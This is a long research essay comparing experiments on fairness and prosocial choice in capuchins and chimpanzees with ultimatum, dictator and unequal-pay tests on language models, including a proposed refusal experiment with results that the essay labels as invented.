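There is some evidence that **permission to stop** could work as a reward. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme gave models ways to leave a conversation. The models left in 0.28% to 32% of continuations of real conversations, depending on the model and the method. After corrections, the researchers estimate that the real rate would be 0.06% to 7%. But permission to stop is an awkward reward for a test of refusal, because an agent that stopped working in protest would be giving itself the reward.

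Researchers could first check whether a model treats the proposed pay as desirable. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment. For some models the two generally matched, though more closely in some conditions than in others. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study by Ren and colleagues in which models chose between pairs of experiences. A preference scale fitted to these choices predicted them with 84.6% accuracy, and a readout of the models' internal activity predicted them with 82.9% accuracy. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the preferences are more than an artifact of the text the models produce.

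These checks would help exclude rewards that a model is indifferent to, but we would still know less about the remaining rewards than we do about food. A hungry monkey works harder for a grape than a full one does, and an experimenter could check whether a model similarly puts in less effort once it has plenty of credits. In the illustration, the pay is credits that have passed whatever checks are available.

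### What counts as a refusal

The task should be so simple that the agent can't fail at it and has no reason to object. In each round, the experimenter gives the agent a short code and asks for it back, as the experimenter did with a stone in the capuchin experiment. The agent has four commands: return the code, decline the round, accept the credits or decline the credits. Declining either the round or the credits counts as a refusal, and the experimenter records the two kinds separately.

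The commands let an experimenter distinguish refusals from complaints. If an agent writes that its colleague seems to be earning more, then returns the code and accepts the credits, it has complained but not refused. Chatbots are often polite, so an experimenter who judged refusals by tone would probably get many cases wrong.

Safety refusals, in which a model declines a request that it classes as harmful, should be rare when the request is to repeat a code. Any that remain should be about as frequent under equal pay as under unequal pay, as should refusals by agents that decline credits because an AI has no use for them. The difference between conditions therefore matters more than the raw refusal rate. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* supports treating safety refusals as a separate category. In up to 13% of continuations, a model left the conversation without refusing the request. Jailbreaks,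 which are prompts designed to get round safety training, tended to reduce refusals but increase departures.

The same study shows that how an exit is offered matters. When the researchers asked a model whether it wanted to leave, 22% of the apparent departures were false positives. An exit command that the agent has to choose for itself is probably safer, but the experimenter should try more than one method.

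Errors such as garbled commands, lost connections and unfinished replies also need their own category. The experimenter should report how many occur in each condition, since a longer description of other people's pay could cause more of them.

A model trained extensively to be helpful may rarely refuse anything, and if refusals were close to zero in every condition, the test would show very little. One alternative is to adapt the choice tasks that Oberliessen and Kalenscher recommend. A rat gets one pellet whichever compartment it enters, but its choice determines whether its partner gets one pellet or three. In the control condition, a toy rat replaces the partner. An AI agent could similarly receive 2 credits either way and decide whether the other seat gets 2 or 10.

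This version would let a cooperative model easily express a preference. However, an agent gives up nothing by avoiding the unequal option, so the preference could be very weak. The agent could also be choosing matching numbers out of habit, but then it should also choose them when the other seat is empty.

### How the agent learns what its partner earns

A capuchin can see its neighbour eat the grape, but a language-model agent usually has to read about its partner's pay. A sentence such as "Worker B earns 10 credits" is a strong hint that the experiment is about pay.

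The agent may also infer more from its partner's pay than the experimenter intended. Lin describes a study in which researchers raised the price of a product from $5 to $8 and asked a model about buying it. The model assumed that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and over part of the range it became more likely to buy as the price went up. Similarly, an agent that learns that its partner earns five times as much may assume that the partner is more senior or does better work. An agent that accepts 2 credits for either reason could still object to unequal pay for equal work.

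Stating in the prompt that a coin flip set the pay would prevent the assumption that pay reflects merit, as it did in the Worker C experiment. But models tend to put unusual emphasis on whatever a prompt spells out, so the experimenter could run half of the tests with the explanation and half without.

In this example, a ledger appears before every round in every condition. It lists the work done and credits paid at each seat, always in the same format, so only the entries differ. The partner goes first, and the agent sees the partner's pay in time to refuse its own. After the last round, the experimenter asks the agent what each seat earned, because the agent can't have objected to a difference in pay that it didn't notice.

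The ledger should also show who decides the pay. Chimpanzees refused much more often when a person handed out the food than when a machine did. An agent might likewise respond differently if a manager chooses to pay it 2 credits than if an automatic rule sets that amount. All four conditions should use the same source of pay, and a second round of testing could use a different one.

### Four conditions with invented results

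The conditions follow the animal controls, with 200 runs in each. A run counts as a refusal if the agent refuses at least once.

| Condition | What the ledger shows | Animal equivalent | Runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | Agent 2 credits, partner 2 | Both animals get cucumber | 8 (4%) |
| Partner paid more | Agent 2, partner 10 | The partner gets a grape | 44 (22%) |
| Empty seat | Agent 2, vacant seat 10 | A grape goes into an empty cage | 42 (21%) |
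| Given to nobody | Agent 2, partner 2, with a 10-credit rate on display | The experimenter shows a grape, then gives both animals cucumber | 40 (20%) |

In the first two rows, the odds of refusal are 44/156, or 0.282, with a better-paid partner and 8/192, or 0.042, with equal pay. Taken alone, these rows look like strong evidence of inequity aversion, with an odds ratio of about 6.8.

The empty seat changes the picture. The odds there are 42/158, or 0.266, so the ratio between a better-paid partner and an empty seat is only about 1.06. Refusals differ by 1 percentage point. The standard error of that difference is

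√(0.22 × 0.78/200 + 0.21 × 0.79/200) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +9 points. The agent refuses when better pay is on display, and there is no sign that it matters whether anyone receives it. This is the pattern that the disappointment hypothesis predicts, and it resembles the one in the pooled animal data.

The result would not prove that the partner is irrelevant, because an effect of up to 9 points would still be possible. The experimenter would need about 1,000 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between, say, 22% and 17%.

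The agent still has a partner in the last condition, which tests whether being alone itself affects refusals. Refusals remain at 20%, so the lack of a partner probably isn't what kept them high in the empty-seat condition.

Social comparison would produce a pattern more like 4%, 22%, 6% and 5%. The difference between a better-paid partner and an empty seat would be 16 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 23 and an odds ratio of about 4.4. If both controls were around 12%, disappointment and social comparison would probably both be contributing. A result of 4%, 22%, 21% and 5% would be stranger, because it would suggest that the agent objects to better pay going elsewhere, even to an empty seat.

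Even the clearest social pattern would only show functional inequity aversion, meaning that the agent behaves as if it were averse to unequal pay. It might behave this way because it is continuing a familiar story about an underpaid worker, or because it has recognised the capuchin experiment.

### Why 200 runs are not 200 animals

Running one model 200 times per condition with one prompt gives a good estimate of how that model responds to that prompt, but no information about other models or prompts. The 2003 study tested only five capuchins, but each had her own genes, history and temperament, so a reaction that most of them shared could plausibly be common among capuchins.

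Lin explains that fresh runs with the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's possible answers, but they are not independent in the way different people are. Treating them as separate participants makes the sample look bigger than it is and the intervals too narrow. More randomness doesn't help. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a model on a high-randomness setting still samples from a single distribution. The interval of −7 to +9 therefore applies only to this model with this prompt.

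That is a serious limitation, because small changes in wording can have large effects. In one study that Lin cites, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' moral preferences. The 22% in the illustration might fall to 5% if the ledger called the credits "wages".

A standard formula from survey research shows how much this matters:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

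Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per wording, and ρ is the share of the variation in refusals that comes from the wording. If ρ is 0.2, which is again an invented figure, the 200 runs in one condition are worth the following:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | About 5 |
| 10 | 20 | About 42 |
| 40 | 5 | About 111 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

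With a single wording, 10,000 runs would give only about as much information as 5 independent runs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to plan their sample around independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of responses.

The same 200 runs would be better used to test eight models, each on 25 different combinations of scenario and wording. The workers could be translators, warehouse staff or programs sharing a server. The amounts, the name of the currency and the order of the seats should also vary.

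Each combination should go through all four conditions, so that the experimenter compares each combination with itself. *Position* recommends this for animals, using Pavlov's dogs as an example. If one dog hears a tone that comes with food and another dog does not, the second may salivate less in general, so testing one dog with two tones is better. This is easier with a language model, because each run can start with no memory of the others, while a monkey that has earned grapes may remember them when it gets cucumber.

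Because runs take so little effort, an experimenter could also try dozens of prompts and report only the one that gave the most striking result. The experimenter can prevent this by naming the decisive comparison in advance and reporting it for every model and wording. In this test, that comparison is between a better-paid partner and an empty seat.

Eight models would still not be equivalent to eight species, or even to eight unrelated animals. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework* notes that language models are not independent of one another, and many were trained on much the same text. If all eight refused more often when a partner earned more, the cause could be text they were all trained on.

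## Dividing a sum of money: chimpanzees and language models

In the ultimatum game, unlike in the capuchin experiment, a player who refuses a poor share also leaves the other player with nothing. *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007) reports that people usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum and routinely refuse offers below 20%.

### The smallest share worth accepting

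Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder's break-even share is α/(1 + 2α). To derive it, take the whole sum as 1, and suppose the proposer offers a share s that is less than half. The proposer would keep 1 − s, which puts the responder 1 − 2s behind. Accepting is therefore worth

s − α(1 − 2s)

Refusing is worth 0, so the responder accepts if s is at least α(1 − 2s), which rearranges to s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, or

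s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

As α increases from 0, the limit rises towards one half but never reaches it, because an equal offer gives neither player less than the other. The size of the sum cancels out, so the limit is the same percentage of $10 as of $10,000.

Researchers can also work backwards from the lowest share a subject accepts, s, to estimate α, using α = s/(1 − 2s). A lowest accepted share of 20% gives an α of one third, and 40% gives an α of 2. But if a subject accepts the lowest offer in the experiment, the calculation gives only the maximum possible α. For example, if the lowest offer is 2 out of 10, an animal that always accepts it could have an α anywhere from zero to one third.

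### Raisins on a sliding tray

Jensen and colleagues tested 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig with two sliding trays, each holding one dish of raisins for the proposer and one for the responder. The proposer chose a tray and pulled it halfway, which brought a rod within the responder's reach. The responder could accept by pulling the tray the rest of the way, so that both could eat. If the responder did not pull within a minute, the experimenter took all the food away.

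One tray always held an 8/2 split, with eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The other tray varied:

| Alternative to 8/2 | Proposers chose 8/2 | Responders refused 8/2 | Responders refused the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| Another 8/2 | – | 11% | – |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% | 44% |

In an earlier study with the same four games, people refused 8/2 most often when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and hardly ever when the only alternative was 10/0. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain this difference, because it considers only the outcome, and 8/2 is the same outcome in every game. People also care about what the proposer could have offered instead. The chimpanzees' refusals went slightly in the opposite direction, but the differences between games were not significant.

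The chimpanzees didn't seem upset either. They had tantrums or made displays in fewer than 2% of trials, compared with 40% in an earlier experiment where the same animals had their food taken away. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees are rational maximisers, meaning they take whatever they can get and ignore what anyone else gets.

Accepting two raisins out of ten shows only that α is no more than about one third. The 10/0 offers are a stricter test. The responder loses nothing by refusing one, and refusing closes a gap of ten raisins, so a chimpanzee with any α above zero should always refuse. The responders accepted 56% of these offers. A purely selfish chimpanzee wouldn't care either way, so this fits selfishness better than a dislike of inequality. But a chimpanzee that didn't understand the game might do the same.

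### Could the chimpanzees refuse?

Jensen and colleagues checked whether their chimpanzees understood the apparatus. In one check, a chimpanzee on its own had to choose the tray with more food in the partner's dish, then walk through to the partner's cage to eat it. The chimpanzees chose the correct tray more often than chance. In another check, pulling the rod brought no food, and the chimpanzees refrained from pulling only about 64% of the time. They may therefore have accepted some of the zero offers out of a habit of pulling.

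The minute's wait is another problem, because a responder who wants to get on to the next trial may accept almost anything. Smith and Silberberg had people play a similar game in which they had to wait to refuse, and they accepted most offers, as the apes had. Later papers disagree on whether the wait that had this effect was one minute or five.

In *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013) replaced the trays with tokens. One token stood for three pieces of banana for each chimpanzee, and the other stood for five for the proposer and one for the responder. The proposer picked a token and passed it through the mesh to the responder, who could accept by handing it to the experimenter or refuse by keeping it for 30 seconds. In a separate preference test, the proposer gave the token straight to the experimenter while an untrained chimpanzee sat next door.

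| Proposer and responder | Chose equal split in preference test | Chose equal split in ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| KT and GA | 13% | 58% |
| LA and SH | 0% | 71% |
| MS and RT | 17% | 67% |
| SH and LA | 14% | 92% |

All four proposers chose the equal split more often when they needed the responder's cooperation. Young children tested with stickers also chose it more often in the ultimatum game than other children did when alone. Proctor and colleagues concluded that humans and chimpanzees have similar preferences about dividing rewards.

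However, no chimpanzee or child ever refused an offer, and the experimenters had never taught them that they could. Henrich and Silk (2013), in *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game*, object that the proposers can hardly have been responding to a threat of refusal if the responders didn't know they could refuse. They suggest that the extra step confused the proposers or made them reluctant to hand over the more valuable token, which would push their choices towards 50%. Only the results for LA and SH differ significantly from 50%, and those two rows show the same pair of animals with the roles swapped.

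Proctor and colleagues selected their subjects in a way that makes confusion a more likely explanation. To enter the study, a proposer had to choose the selfish token in at least 18 of 24 training trials. All proposers therefore started out choosing mostly selfishly, and any later confusion would have looked like a move towards fairness.

Proctor and colleagues reply that proposers might expect trouble from their partners because of experience outside the laboratory. One chimpanzee, RT, for example, spat water at her partner three times and twice hit the mesh between them. This explanation is possible, but such incidents were too rare to show any link with the offers.

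Bueno-Guerra, Völter and colleagues, in *Bargaining in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, had four pairs play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. They shortened the wait required to refuse an offer to 15 seconds, but responders still accepted every offer above zero. Proposers gave more in the dictator game than they did when alone, especially when giving lost them nothing. In the ultimatum game, proposers offered less from session to session, perhaps to punish partners for refusing zero offers. A strategic proposer would have offered more after a refusal.

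Apes do refuse offers when refusing gets them more food. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) gave some responders another source of food. A responder facing a 5/1 split could slide a door one way to accept its one piece, or the other way to get two pieces and leave the proposer with nothing. Both species used this option to reject unequal offers, and proposers made fairer offers when the responder had it. A completely selfish ape would also refuse, since two pieces are better than one. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) found that chimpanzees raised their offers over time when two proposers competed for one responder.

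So chimpanzee proposers can probably take into account what a responder can do. There is only very weak evidence that responders will give up food because a division is unfair.

### Paying a language model

An experimenter can explain the game to a language model in a few sentences, and the model can refuse an offer with one word instead of waiting a minute, as the chimpanzees had to. But finding a reward that matters to the model is as hard as it is in an unequal-pay test.

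Johnson and Obradovich made an early attempt to solve this in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism in an artificially intelligent agent* (2023). They paid OpenAI models in text tokens, which the company charges its customers for. When nobody else was involved, only the most capable model usually chose the largest payment. The same model was the most generous in the dictator game, and gave more to other AI agents than to the experimenter or a charity. The payment was real in the sense that tokens cost money, but extra tokens, like a computing budget, are useful to a model only if it is trying to do something with them.

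### From $10 to $10,000

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play an ultimatum game for imaginary dollars, with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. In separate runs, they asked each model for the lowest share a responder should accept.

The last column below applies the backwards formula to each model's average limit. The results are only a rough guide, since the averages combine very different situations.

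| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Mistral's α of 7.1 looks extraordinary, but near one half a small change in the limit makes an enormous difference to α.

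Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the logical *Star Trek* character, a model offers as little as possible and accepts almost anything. In "human mode", it makes fairly even offers and rejects low ones. In "altruistic mode", it gives away well over half. Individual models switched between patterns depending on the stakes and the players. Llama 3.3, for example, offered an AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself, but recommended offering about 20% when advising a person.

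DeepSeek's offers show how much depends on the details. These figures come from Araujo and Uhlig's regression, which accounts for 94% of the variation in its offers:

| DeepSeek's role | Offer at $10 | Offer at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing for itself against an AI | 54% | 6% |
| Playing for itself against a person | 50% | 50% |
| Advising a person against an AI | 10% | 10% |
| Advising a person against a person | 49% | 46% |

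Under the formula, stakes don't affect percentages, so no single pair of values for α and β would produce all of these results. Strategy might explain some of them. The minimum share that DeepSeek would accept from another AI fell from about 19% at $10 to 9% at $10,000, so it may have predicted that AI opponents would accept less when the stakes were high.

The altruistic pattern is the most surprising of the three, although some people also give away more than half. Proctor and colleagues mention a whale-hunting community in Indonesia whose average offer is 58%. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training made the models overly polite, but they did not test this by comparing them with versions that had skipped this training.

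The models' explanations suggest caution more than kindness. Many described refusal as the main risk and recommended a generous offer to avoid it. When advising a person playing against an AI, Mistral suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9 so that the person would be more likely to get something. Such an offer may reflect poor negotiating, even if the division itself can be called altruistic. As Araujo and Uhlig warn, the explanations are not reliable evidence of how a model reached its offer.

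Some offers of nearly 100% could be the result of ambiguous wording. The prompt told the model that it had $10 "to distribute" between the players, while the reply form had one box for the amount to keep and another for the amount to "distribute". A model that used "distribute" in the prompt's sense would enter $0 to keep and $10 to distribute, which would count as an offer of 100%. The experiment would be worth repeating with boxes labelled "for me" and "for the other player".

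Araujo and Uhlig also calculate how much of the best possible payoff each proposer would lose. They assume that people refuse offers below 25% and that an AI opponent has the same minimum as the model making the offer. Every model loses a large share in at least some situations, either by offering too much or by offering too little. Llama 3.3, playing for itself against an AI, loses 96% because it gives almost everything away. DeepSeek, advising a person against an AI, loses everything because it offers less than it would accept itself.

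### An α that does not match the behaviour

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated α and β for Gemma-7B, a small Google model. The model played the ultimatum game 100 times in each configuration, with sums from 2 to 10 and offers in whole numbers. The lowest offer it accepted more than half the time was close to 1, and the researchers write that it accepts any positive offer. Their estimates were 0.454 for α and 0.542 for β.

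These claims are inconsistent. An α of 0.454 implies that the smallest share the model should accept is 0.454/1.908, or about 24%. If the total is 10, it should refuse offers of 1 or 2 and accept 3. To accept 1, it would need an α of no more than 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

The whole-number offers might explain the discrepancy. The smallest positive offer is 1, which is half of a sum of 2 but only a tenth of a sum of 10. If a responder accepts 1 every time, its lowest accepted share averages about 21% across the nine sums. Putting that average into the backwards formula gives an α of 0.375, even though the responder has never refused anything. If the lowest offer it accepted were 2 instead of 1 when the sum was 5, α would be about 0.45. Corazzini and colleagues do not show their calculation in the article, so this is only a possible explanation, but an α close to theirs could come from the choice of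 sums alone.

The estimate of β is also weak, because Corazzini and colleagues base it on the model's average offer, and a proposer in an ultimatum game may offer half just to avoid refusal. Their conclusion that Gemma reverses the human pattern, showing more aversion to being ahead than to being behind, therefore has little support.

### Dictators with nothing to fear

In the dictator game, the other player cannot punish a low offer, so generosity is easier to interpret. Under the formula, a player who is ahead and gives away a dollar loses that dollar but narrows the gap by two, for a net gain of 2β − 1. The player should therefore give nothing if β is below 0.5 and exactly half if it is above 0.5.

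Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten models. They chose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that others could repeat the work. Eight are small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran fewer tests on the other two, which are larger models from Meta's Llama 4 family. All ten are well behind the strongest models of December 2026, as are those Araujo and Uhlig tested, the newest of which is GPT-5 mini.

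Cook and colleagues varied the sum and the model's role. The model either advised "Player A", was told about Player A and then asked to take that part, or played directly against the user. Their regressions give these approximate offers for six of the models:

| Model | Advising Player A | Taking Player A's part | Playing the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
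| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Most models offered close to half as players, but several recommended offering much less as advisers. Araujo and Uhlig found the same for four of their six models. This may be because an assistant advising someone is supposed to look after that person's interests. The size of the sum made no meaningful difference here, unlike in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game.

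As with the chimpanzees, it is unclear whether the models understood the game. Cook and colleagues used an unusual version in which the recipient can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps everything, so a selfish dictator benefits from rejection. Yet Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", which would matter only in an ultimatum game. Gemma 3, which offered nothing, wrote "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Both models answered as if rejection would hurt them. A model that mistakes this game for the ultimatum game may be generous only to avoid a rejection that can't hurt it.

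As a check, the researchers ran a "pie game", in which the other player chooses which portion to take. The best offer is half, and the models came close to it, but a model that always splits evenly would pass this check without understanding the game.

### How strongly do the models dislike inequality?

Cook and colleagues fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula with some randomness added. They publish their estimates as logarithms and swap the usual meanings of α and β. When the logarithms are converted back, the weight on being ahead is 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every other model with an estimate. The weight on being behind is between about 1.1 and 3.3. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered zero. Cook and colleagues put typical human values for both weights between 0.4 and 0.5, and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality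 than people are.

Taken literally, a weight above 1 on being ahead means that a model would throw money away to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered very implausible. The experiment did not test this, because the models could only give money to the other player.

The numbers are also less certain than they look. The fitted model has three unknowns: the two weights and the amount of randomness, λ. But the predicted offers depend on only two quantities, which determine how quickly offers become rarer on either side of one half:

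(2β − 1)/λ below half, and (1 + 2α)/λ above half

Here α and β have their usual meanings. Weights of α = 1 and β = 1 with λ = 0.3 give 3.3 and 10, as do α = 2.5 and β = 1.5 with λ = 0.6. Both sets of values predict the same offers, so we can't tell from the offers alone which is right.

They can still show whether β is above or below 0.5, and for most of the models it is above, which fits their tendency to split the money evenly. The claim that the models dislike inequality more strongly than people do depends on the exact size of the weights, so it needs better evidence.

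### The dictator game as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In one version, a trader holds $100,000 in foreign currency and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer rejects the offer, the trader gets the full market price. The discount corresponds to the share given away in the dictator game, and the most profitable discount is again zero.

Offers generally moved towards zero as the disguises became more anonymous and less like sharing. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency versions. The models' written reasoning suggests this happened partly because they no longer connected the problem with research on dictator and ultimatum games.

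This is good evidence that the models' generosity depends on how an experimenter describes the game. It is weaker evidence that the generosity was shallow, because the disguise changes the moral situation as well as the wording. Many people who would share a windfall with a stranger wouldn't give a bank a discount for no reason. A better disguise would make the famous game hard to recognize but keep a recipient with a plausible claim to half the money.

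### Personas and control vectors

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a described person. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans from a public collection as personas, including a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% of the variation in any other model's. Gemma 3 was more generous with a persona than without one, though less so if the described person had studied business, education or a technical subject.

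The other models mostly kept offering about half and changed their explanations to suit the character. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45%, with an explanation that cited her professional values. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2026) likewise found that giving models human-like identities did not make them behave like people in dictator games, and that the effects varied between models without a clear pattern.

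Cook and colleagues had more success when they altered the models' internal activity directly. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called it "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent". The average difference in internal activity between the two is called a control vector. The researchers could then add or subtract this vector, at any strength, while the model worked on another problem.

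They built the vector from the currency version, but it also changed offers in the ordinary dictator game. Pushing towards "rational" moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards "fair" moved them towards half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 began to offer equal splits.

The vector's transfer from one game to the other suggests that it captured something broader than a habit tied to one story. But the researchers made it from instructions to be fair, so it may only be the internal equivalent of such an instruction. That would explain why it changes the offers, but it wouldn't show that the model already preferred fairness.

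The method was less reliable in a second task, where the model chose whether to accept a job or wait for a better wage. Vectors for patience and for risk tolerance changed Phi 4's choices considerably but had no effect on Gemma 3's.

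## Helping that costs nothing: primates and teams of AI agents

In the dictator game, a player who keeps all the money may care about the other player but care more about the money. The prosocial choice test removes this conflict by giving the subject the same reward whether or not it helps a partner. The subject chooses between a reward for itself alone (1/0) and a reward for each of them (1/1).

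In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, 1/1 is worth 1, while 1/0 is worth 1 − β because it leaves the chooser one piece ahead. Anyone with a β above zero should therefore choose 1/1. In the dictator game, giving makes sense only if β exceeds 0.5, so the prosocial choice test should detect much weaker concern for the partner.

However, an animal may also prefer 1/1 simply because there is more food on that side. Researchers therefore offer the same choice with no partner present, and look at the difference:

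prosocial effect = share of 1/1 choices with a partner − share of 1/1 choices without one

An animal that picks 1/1 80% of the time in both conditions likes the fuller tray and has shown no interest in its partner. A negative effect would mean that the animal prefers its partner to get nothing. Kopp and colleagues describe a related case in which capuchins passed tokens to a neighbouring monkey, but also passed them when nobody was there.

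### Eighteen indifferent chimpanzees

In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) ran the test at two sites. In Louisiana, seven adults that had lived together for at least 15 years pulled one of two handles. Each handle moved one tray towards the chooser and another towards the enclosure opposite. In Texas, 11 chimpanzees pulled one of two hoses, which brought food within reach of the chooser and of a neighbour behind a wire mesh.

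| | Louisiana | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1 choices when alone | 56% | 48% |
| 1/1 choices with a partner | 58% | 48% |
| Effect of a partner on the odds of choosing 1/1 (95% interval) | × 1.11 (0.77 to 1.59) | × 1.11 (0.87 to 1.43) |
| Effect of position on the same odds | × 1.95 if on the right | × 1.56 if on the upper tray |

None of the 18 chimpanzees chose the 1/1 option significantly more often with a partner than alone. The location of the food affected their choices more than whether another chimpanzee would get any.

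Silk and colleagues calculated that if the Louisiana chimpanzees had been 15% more likely to choose 1/1 with a partner, there would have been only a 3.5% chance that none of them would have shown that preference. A weaker preference is harder to rule out. Starting from 56%, the Louisiana interval runs from about 50% to 67%.

The Texas sessions also included an attention check, in which one tray fed only the chooser and the other fed only the neighbour's side. The chimpanzees chose their own food in 92% of these trials when alone and 94% with a partner. They were therefore watching their own food, but they could have done equally well without understanding that they were feeding their neighbour. Silk and colleagues think they did understand, partly because neighbours sometimes begged and because every Louisiana chimpanzee had been on both sides of the apparatus. The experiment had no condition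 in which a preference was especially likely, such as a mother choosing for her offspring, so it is hard to know how sensitive the test was.

Keith Jensen, who later ran the ultimatum game with raisins, led a similar study in Leipzig, *What's in it for me?* (2006). Chimpanzees pulled a rope to bring food closer, which moved another piece of food further away. In one experiment they chose between food for themselves only (1/0) and food for both chimpanzees (1/1). In others the chooser got nothing either way, and could send food to another chimpanzee or, according to the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006), to an empty room. The chimpanzees were neither altruistic nor spiteful. The experiments where the chooser got nothing are a useful addition because it had no food of its own to distract it, though it also had little reason to pay attention.

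### Tokens and noisy wrapping

*Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees* (Horner, Carter and colleagues, 2011) reported the opposite result. The researchers tested seven females, each with three different partners, and used tokens instead of trays. According to Scientific American, the chooser picked from 30 tokens, 15 in each of two colours, while her partner watched through wire mesh. One colour earned each chimpanzee a piece of banana, and the other earned one only for the chooser. The experimenters wrapped the banana in paper that was loud to open, so the chooser could hear her partner being fed.

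All seven chimpanzees preferred the token that fed both. They chose it more often when their partner waited patiently or gently drew attention to herself. According to EarthSky, they chose it less often for partners that begged persistently or spat water at them. Horner and colleagues concluded that the choosers were not giving in to intimidation. The choices could also have caused the begging and spitting, since a partner that keeps getting nothing has more reason to make a fuss.

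The psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of the raisin experiment, called Horner and colleagues' results "uninterpretable" in The New York Times (2011). They had run the sessions without a partner after the sessions with one, so the chimpanzees might have grown tired of the two-piece option. This objection is serious because the conclusion depends on comparing the two sets of sessions. The experimenters could have avoided it by testing half the animals in the opposite order.

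### Why the results differ

Live Science's *Like Humans, Chimps Show Selfless Behaviors* reports that Horner's team blamed the earlier failures on complicated equipment and on animals sitting too far apart. A chimpanzee that doesn't realise its choice feeds its neighbour will look indifferent even if it cares.

Position habits can also hide a preference. If the experimenter alternates the sides, a chimpanzee that always pulls the right-hand handle will choose 1/1 in half of the trials, whether or not a partner is present. If habit decides half of all choices, the measured effect will be half the true one. Position habits should matter less when the animal picks from a mixed pile of tokens.

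The amount of food can produce the opposite error. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, chimpanzees were slightly more likely to choose the option that fed a partner, whether or not they got food themselves. The preference disappeared when the researchers put equal amounts of food on both sides but left one piece where the partner couldn't get it. This suggests that the chimpanzees had been drawn to the larger amount of food.

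A chooser's own reward can be distracting too. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which capuchins chose prosocially only when their own reward came after a delay. Five-year-old children did not choose prosocially in the same experiment, and seven-year-olds did so only when they got the better reward themselves. Few people would conclude that five-year-olds don't care about anyone else, so a chimpanzee's failure shouldn't be treated as strong evidence of indifference either.

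Whether begging increases helping is less clear. *The influence of kin relationship and reciprocal context* cites a proposal by Yamamoto and Tanaka that chimpanzees help only when another asks. Kopp and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this proposal: chimpanzees could remove a peg to release food to another, and did so more often when the recipient was actively asking. But *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* lists a prosocial choice study in which a partner's reaching for the food made no difference. A request may matter mainly when the chooser would otherwise not notice what its partner wants.

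More recent experiments suggest that a chimpanzee's choices depend on its relationship with its partner. In *Chimpanzees provide benefits to conspecifics after receiving assistance* (2015), a partner gave up a chance to take two pieces of food and let the subject choose instead. The subject could take two pieces for itself and none for the partner, or two for each. It chose two for each about 75% of the time. When an experimenter gave the subject the same choice, it chose at random. The food was identical in both cases, so a preference for the larger amount can't explain the difference. Only six of the 12 chimpanzees passed the comprehension checks and took part.

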